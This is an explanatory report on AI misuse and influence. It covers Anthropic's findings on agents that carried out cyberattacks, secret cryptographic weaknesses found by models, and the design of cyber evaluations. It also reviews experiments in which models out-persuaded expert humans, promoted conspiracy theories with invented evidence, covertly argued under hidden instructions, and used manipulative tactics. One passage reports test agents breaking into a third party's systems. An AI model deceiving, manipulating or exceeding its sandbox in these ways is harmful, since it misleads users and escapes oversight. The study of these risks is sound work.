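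The 67 per cent does not measure text-only misuse, because four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs as well as write them. Claude may therefore have tested some of the malicious software itself.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, adding up ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The score does not predict whether an attack would succeed, and someone who wrote working malicious software but never used it could still score fairly high.

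Technical skill and the number of techniques used were poor guides to risk. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number, but the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. The attackers had built software around Claude Code that let it carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next, with people stepping in at only a few points. Guru and colleagues call this orchestration and conclude that it now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does.

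That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the finding about malicious software. Much of it comes from one campaign, and the researchers could not count orchestration as they did other behaviour because ATT&CK has no category for it. The scoring also gives extra weight to hands-on work inside a network, so users who did such work scored higher partly by design. People who used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those who used coding agents, which is surprising if running the attack matters so much. One explanation is that the score includes potential harm, which a program can pose before anyone runs it.

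The 832 accounts may not represent attackers in general either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.

### Who performed the last step

The September 2026 report has more examples of orchestration. Anthropic places its cyber cases on a spectrum, from people who talked to Claude about their software to agents that attacked several victims at once for hours or days. The table also sorts some of the fraud and influence cases in a similar way, by who or what put Claude's work into effect.

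| Case | What Claude did | Who or what put it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on people in Iran | Wrote and tested software and fake login pages | The operator |
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | People running a network of accounts |
| Russian state media | Wrote articles and broadcast copy | Editors and broadcasters |
| Dating-app fraud | Wrote messages from invented people | The company's apps, automatically |
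| Fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote headlines and stories in fixed batches | Mostly the operator's scripts |
| Espionage against Ukraine and others | Ran much of the operation, including parts of the break-ins | Agents, under human direction |
| Data theft for extortion | Explored victims' systems and took data | Agents, given general goals |
| Attacks on European political groups | Scouted targets and helped extract data | Agents managed by one person |
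| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Held live conversations with the activist's contacts | A shared agent, instructed by a team |

People used the text in the first three cases, and agents acted in the last four. The dating apps and the Bangladeshi operation are intermediate cases, in which Claude wrote the text and ordinary software delivered it, apparently without anyone reading each item first. Removing Claude's tools would not have stopped these operations, because the operators had built the delivery systems themselves. A text-only capability can therefore be used quickly and on a large scale if someone automates the other steps.

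Agents did some of the work that the user would otherwise have had to do. In the espionage campaign, which Anthropic linked to the Russian state, agents registered web addresses, set up the servers behind fraudulent emails, sent the emails and watched for victims. In one of the extortion cases, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The attacker who targeted European political groups worked alone and got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

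People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. More autonomous attacks weren't always more harmful, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic argues that agents mainly make attacks cheaper, so victims who were once not worth the effort become worth attacking.

In these cases, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean gains in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It had no comparison group, so its statements about what the attackers could have done without AI are expert estimates. These estimates are easier to accept for one person attacking 42 organisations than for a state intelligence service, which could have hired more staff.

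### When the output is a discovery

A discovery can be dangerous before anyone has built anything with it. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and many of its methods rely on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. A much faster way to solve one of these problems could fit in a short document, yet it might threaten every system that relies on that problem.

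Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and kept their methods secret.

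An attacker who obtained such a finding might still need the expertise to turn it into a working attack, enough computing power, and access to the encrypted data. It is unclear how much work would remain. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

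The case for secrecy is that replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to change their own systems several years from now, but have moved the change up to the first half of 2027. American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Until organisations finish the change, a published method could help attackers, and specialists would know where to look from just the name of an affected algorithm. Changing later also won't protect messages that someone has already copied. The National Security Agency, the American intelligence agency that advises on protecting classified systems, has said that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

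Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two other attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other targeted a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both as substantial advances that did not affect any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

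Secrecy also has drawbacks. Before the joint statement, Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public and security specialists had to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs", while the experts who knew more had to stay silent. Johnson described rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. An organisation that doesn't know which of its systems are affected can't easily decide which to replace first.

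Outside experts can't check a secret finding, and people often still have to do the checking. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), uses the July findings to explain why some results are easier to check than others. Anyone could confirm the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, which takes a few hours. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert often still has to make sure it proves the right statement.

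Neither company has disclosed what tools the models had when they helped to find the December weaknesses, or how the models and researchers divided the work, so the discoveries can't be classified as text-only or tool-enabled. A model could write out a mathematical argument without tools, but running programs might help it search for weaknesses and test its ideas.

If the models needed long computer searches, restricting their tools would make similar discoveries harder, but if they mostly reasoned in text, developers would have to rely on controlling who can use the models and what the models will help with. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

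### Why cyber tests now give models a computer

A text-only cyber test might ask a model to answer security questions, find a flaw in code or write a program. Evaluators may run the program to mark it, but the model doesn't see the result. In a test where the model operates a computer, evaluators might hide a secret in a practice system. The model enters commands, reads the results and keeps trying until it finds the secret or reaches a limit.

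In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) describe an experiment that falls between these two designs. In June 2023 they asked four people, three of whom had never written code, to play online hacking games with either ChatGPT or a search engine to help them. The players had to find information hidden on a server or a website, and they entered the commands themselves. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands more quickly, but they could not easily tell when it was wrong. Four people are far too few to measure uplift, and the model is long out of date.

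A model with its own computer can catch many such errors itself, so a text-only test may greatly underestimate what it could do as an agent. In early 2024, Hamin and Scott saw no evidence that a language model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. Agents have since done so in real attacks, and OpenAI now defines its highest cyber tier by what a model can do with tools.

Testing each technique separately would also miss orchestration, the ability to connect the stages of an attack. The November 2025 campaign stood out because Claude could do this.

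Cyber evaluators also have a practical advantage over those who study biological weapons, because they can let a model attempt a realistic attack on a practice network, then erase the network and start again. Marking is simple because the model either reached the secret hidden in the network or didn't. But the practice network has to be properly isolated, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into a third party's systems during a cybersecurity test.

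A test on a practice network may overstate the danger a model poses if nobody is defending the network, or understate it if real attackers build better software around the model than the evaluators did. Such tests also don't show how much a novice would gain from a chatbot that can only write, so evaluators still need text-only tests with human participants to judge such a chatbot.

Giving the model a computer adds less to a test of fraud or propaganda, because it could show whether the model can set up accounts and send messages, but not whether anyone would believe those messages.

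## How conversation changes beliefs, in experiments and in ordinary use

Researchers can test a model's persuasiveness on people directly and fairly safely, unlike its weapons advice. For example, they can have a model argue about tax policy, measure how far people's opinions move, and correct any falsehoods afterwards.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers first ask participants how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which has a written conversation with a model that argues for the statement, or a control group, which chats with a model about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

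Without a control group, researchers couldn't tell how much of a change came from the argument, because some people answer carelessly the first time and others reconsider when asked again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the treatment group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the model's effect is 10 points, not 12.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are. When answers follow a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If a conversation moves someone up half a standard deviation from the middle of the curve, that person now agrees more strongly than about 69 per cent of people did at the start.

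The size of an effect measured in standard deviations depends on who takes part. If participants' opinions vary widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift is an effect of 0.4. If they began with nearly the same opinion, the standard deviation might be only 10 points, and the same shift would be an effect of 1.0.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

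The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to strangers, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

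| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no convincing sign that any individual human persuader was better than the average for the models. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

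Coaching helped the debaters only a little. They spent another eight hours with a tool that let them argue against the model, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the model would have written at any point. They trailed the models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it. (The first gap looks smaller in the table because the table combines several experiments.) Their own improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

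The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the model and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the two effects is better established, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

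People may be easier to persuade when little is at stake. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Signing a petition is closer to ordinary political behaviour. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed one by 19.7 percentage points.

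Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

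### More information, faster

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this mattered by limiting some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The restricted models were about 4 points less persuasive than the unrestricted models and no more persuasive than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

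This is good evidence that the models' advantage depended on how much they could write in the time available, because the researchers deliberately changed the models' output and assigned participants at random. It does not show whether length or speed mattered more, since the researchers restricted both at once. Some of the advantage may also come from the experiment's rules, which prevented people from pasting in text or typing while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with prepared answers might therefore close part of the gap.

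The extra words mattered partly because they contained more information. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to count factual claims specific enough to check. Unrestricted models made about 37 of these per conversation and restricted models about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted models lower on how strongly they argued and how much they taught. Ratings of how well the model understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

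The link between claims and persuasion is weaker evidence than the restriction experiment, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more claims. It also doesn't explain why the coached debaters, who made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, were just as persuasive as the restricted models, which made 12. Either the debaters had some other strength, or claims matter less than the overall pattern suggests.

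More worryingly, the claims did not have to be true to persuade, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Getting people to act may require a different approach. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier findings that information-dense conversations, which are effective at changing opinions, are less effective at prompting political action. In the donation experiment, they therefore told the model to concentrate on what a donation would achieve.

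There is less support for the common fear that models will persuade people by tailoring arguments to each person. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study by AISI and other researchers in which more than 42,000 British people discussed politics with 19 models. Opinions moved by around 10 points on average. Models were more persuasive when they included many facts, but adapting their answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Extra training for persuasion mattered more than model size, which suggests that someone who could retrain a small downloadable model might get much of the persuasiveness of a larger one.

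That study is a limited test of personalisation, though. A chatbot that someone has used for months may know far more about them than their age and politics, and the person may have come to trust it.

### Conspiracy theories

If people can't tell accurate claims from false ones, a model might be able to argue for a falsehood as effectively as for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again afterwards.

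The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies using the same method had found almost no change in people who discussed something else. The figures below are therefore changes from before to after the conversation.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
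| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first result in the table, 13.6 points, equals 1.19 standard deviations. This effect is very large partly because the researchers chose people who were unsure. Their starting opinions were close together, so one standard deviation was only about 11 points. Committed believers and firm sceptics might move much less.

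GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as did the version without safeguards. Participants also rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than those that argued against them. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models arguing against the theories were contradicting participants, who already found the theories somewhat plausible.

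Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments was much more effective than those safeguards. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to. In some of these, it started presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

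Even when instructed to be accurate, the model was still about 64 per cent as persuasive as before when it did argue for a theory. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, so a fact-checker who examined each statement separately might find nothing wrong.

An instruction to be accurate also protects people only if whoever controls the model wants it to be accurate. Restrictions that a developer builds into the model are harder for a user to remove. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed all the models to invent evidence, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote. Belief fell by an average of 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. In those conversations, 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 80 per cent for Grok 4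 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude raised belief the most of the four, even though a larger share of Grok's and Gemini's claims were false.

Corrections worked well in the first experiment. After the main conversation, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and gave them a second conversation with rebuttals of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending nearly 6 points below where it had started. But everyone received this correction immediately, from a source with access to exactly what the first model had claimed. Someone misled by a chatbot at home might never see a correction, or might see one that dealt with different claims.

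Some differences also favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. In the last experiment, people drafted social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for one raised that share by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. But the posts were only drafts, so the experiment measured what people said they would share.

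### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments the participants had agreed to discuss the subject, whereas a persuader normally has to find people willing to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that advantage. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited American voters to use it as an everyday assistant. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks.

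In the covert group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers chose this policy because few people have fixed opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. During the final survey, people in one of those groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

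Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points). If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert effect would move a person from the middle to just above 51 per cent of the original group, and the open conversation would move the same person above 64 per cent. Velez and colleagues also treated a survey question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. The covert arguments changed about 1 per cent of the votes, and the open conversation changed 21 per cent.

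The covert persuasion may not have worked at all. The 95 per cent interval for the opinion measure starts almost exactly at zero, and the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction. For the imaginary referendum, the interval runs from a shift of 1.6 percentage points away from the intended position to 3.7 towards it.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to every participant's chatbot, and by the end 60 per cent of the covert group had seen a mention. Even so, the subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of that group's conversations.

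The rarity of the covert arguments can't explain the whole difference. For people who received them because of the secret instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Covert conversations also contained fewer words about basic income, a median of 54 compared with 212 in the open one. The weaker effect of these short passages fits the evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of information.

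Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but some people in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. If it faded as much as the models' effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would eventually shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05.

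In a separate test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A company could therefore influence people without telling them it was trying to, provided they had already chosen to discuss the subject.

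People in the covert group were somewhat more likely than those in the control group to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations each, although they did not send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would probably increase the effect but would also make the persuasion easier to notice. Outsiders could also look for such a campaign by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

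Recognising an attempt to persuade gives people only partial protection. In the open conversation, people readily recognised that the model was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that telling users that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect.

The field experiment may underestimate what a determined company could do, because the researchers kept the instruction mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive. It may also overestimate the effect in an election, where many people have firmer opinions than they do about basic income. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary than ordinary users.

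### Attention as the limit

The field experiment supports an argument that two writers had made from other evidence. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder. Tadepalli makes a similar case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). People in experiments have volunteered to read long arguments, which suggests that they don't hold their opinions very strongly, whereas a political canvasser has to keep a stranger from closing the door.

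In the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns experimented with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied to its chatbots. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which moved 21 per cent of votes, the campaign would have changed fewer than four votes per thousand people contacted.

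Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending, but they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because the failure of advertisements doesn't show what a chatbot could do in conversation, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An election also has too many causes for anyone to detect an effect of a fraction of a percentage point in the result. Still, the midterms make it unlikely that AI gave a large advantage to the party that spent the most on it.

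Most of the influence operations in Anthropic's threat report also struggled to find an audience, and Tadepalli reports a similar result for the first operations that OpenAI exposed.

Language models save a campaign only part of the cost of persuasion, because the campaign must still pay to get people's attention. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by conventional methods. That saving of between a quarter and about a half would matter to a campaign with a fixed budget.

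Some people ask chatbots about politics without a campaign having to pay for their attention. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that some chatbots were recommending candidates. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is in much the same position as a participant in an experiment. However, such questions are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent were requests for advice on how to vote. They add that people who bring up politics are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade.

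People can be persuaded even when they have strong political feelings. Simon describes experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland in which conversations with a model changed people's preferences between candidates more than conventional video advertisements did.

### Small effects and important people

A small effect could still decide a close election if one company's chatbot reached enough voters. Suppose half of a million voters use the same chatbot, and secret instructions to it switch 1 per cent of them from one candidate to the other. Those 5,000 switches change the margin by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter. But the 1 per cent comes from their estimate for basic income, which is uncertain and probably too high for a contested election. The company would also have to conceal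 the instructions from all those users for weeks.

A persuader can also look for places where people already want to argue. Linch gives the example of researchers in Zurich who secretly posted comments written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did about as well as the top 2 per cent of human users. Some claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the study's unethical methods made it more realistic, since malicious persuaders would also lie. The study is good evidence against the claim that models can persuade people only in paid experiments. It is weaker evidence against the argument about attention, because people on that forum had asked for opposing views.

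Even so, Linch largely agrees that the real-world effect has been small so far. The follow-up essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), places current models between the median person and the median professional at persuasion outside the laboratory. Linch worries about future models, and about forms of influence that experiments with 14-minute conversations don't measure. A model might build a relationship over months, or change what people think everyone else believes. For example, a general who is unsure about joining a coup may care less about the arguments for it than about whether the other generals will join.

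Getting attention is also easier when the target is one important person who already uses a model at work. An official might consult it daily about a decision, and advisers might use the same model to prepare their briefings. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI system could influence someone in conversation and through their allies, their constituents and most of the information they see. If two options seemed almost equally good to the official, a little persuasion could settle the decision without changing a deeply held belief.

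None of the experiments above tested this kind of influence. An official may have expert colleagues and more reason than a volunteer to check a claim, but may also have less time. The conspiracy experiments offer a little evidence about who is easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the model argued, while people who used AI often were harder to persuade. An official who trusts a model and uses it every day would belong to both groups.

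## How manipulation is defined and measured

The persuasion experiments mostly measured how much a conversation changed people's opinions, not whether it did so fairly. Changing someone's mind with good evidence does them no harm, so evaluators looking for dangerous influence need a definition that distinguishes it from honest argument.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a saver asks a chatbot whether to move money into a new fund. If the chatbot sets out both funds' fees and past returns and lets the saver weigh them, it is using rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as open about its aims and based on relevant facts and sound reasons. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny.

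One definition of manipulation is deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. A chatbot might tell a saver considering a new fund that only fools are still in the old one. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, for example by falsely claiming that the offer closes at midnight. A persuader can also deceive with true but selective facts, as in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. Coercion forcibly removes options, as when a bank threatens to freeze the saver's account.

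Appeals to fear are hard to classify, because an accurate warning about a medicine may frighten a patient and still help them decide well. Intention is also hard to establish, since nobody can see whether a model means to bypass someone's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues count particular tactics in the model's text, so they don't have to decide what it intended.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

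Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because it undermines people's ability to make up their own minds. They call this process harm, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what someone believes or does in a way that is against their interests. A chatbot that used invented horror stories to frighten a smoker into quitting would cause process harm but probably no outcome harm.

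Some definitions include a harmful outcome. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the research, describes manipulation as tricking people "into making harmful choices", which would leave out the smoker. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Developers can measure process harm more easily than outcomes before release, because counting tactics requires only samples of the model's writing, while measuring outcomes requires human volunteers. If models that used more tactics always had more influence, the count could replace the experiment with volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues measured both tactics and influence, so they could test whether this was true.

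### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain (3,590 participants), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762).

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

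- **Information cards.** These people did not talk to a model. They turned over cards that mostly favoured one side.
- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use manipulative tactics. Its instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent information.

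Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much more effect a conversation had than something like a campaign leaflet.

| Subject | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money (British version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
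| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a stable and a risky fund | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest part of an extra £1 bonus in the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. They could not ethically cause serious harm, so they used small sums that participants believed were at stake.

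The researchers scored changes of opinion in one of two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who began neutral or on the model's side counted as having a stronger belief if they moved further toward the model's side, for example from 60 to 90. Someone who began on the other side counted as having changed sides only if they crossed 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 49 did not. For each outcome, the researchers calculated an odds ratio comparing people who talked to the model with people who read the cards.

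The researchers measured process harm by looking for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging other people or groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model judged every response in the public policy conversations. They had checked this judge against 5,401 human annotations, but only on policy conversations, so they did not count tactics in the other two subjects.

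The model used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of its responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. These are rates per response, so the share of conversations containing a tactic would be higher. If each response had an independent 8.8 per cent chance, 37 per cent of five-response conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The actual share may be lower, because tactics probably cluster in some conversations.

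The 8.8 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary use either, because the model still had a hidden goal, and most chatbots don't have one when someone asks them for advice.

### Why more tactics did not reliably mean more influence

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | Both versions of the model beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
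| Changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit steering beat both alternatives |
| Commitment in principle | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Commitment of money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

In the policy conversations, the model with explicit instructions used tactics in more than three times as many of its responses as the other version, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome, though a small difference could still exist. Explicit instructions did help on one measure in finance and one in health. On this evidence, a developer can't measure influence by counting tactics.

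Some manipulative tactics may be counterproductive. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

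The outcome measures also can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Both versions of the model could use ordinary facts and arguments, so the study does not show how much of the change in opinion came from manipulative tactics. This is why the researchers called their measure "persuasive efficacy".

Google's list of eight manipulative tactics is also incomplete, because it leaves out appeals to authority. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a much smaller experiment with 120 people, found that manipulative framing significantly affected behaviour. People were most vulnerable to appeals to authority and took longest to recover from them. A model could therefore score well on Google's count while using an effective tactic.

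### Differences between subjects and countries

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing an investment may have helped people engage with the technical details, while Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it duller to talk to. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health conversations. The health cards it was compared with were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and this may partly explain why the model looked weaker in health.

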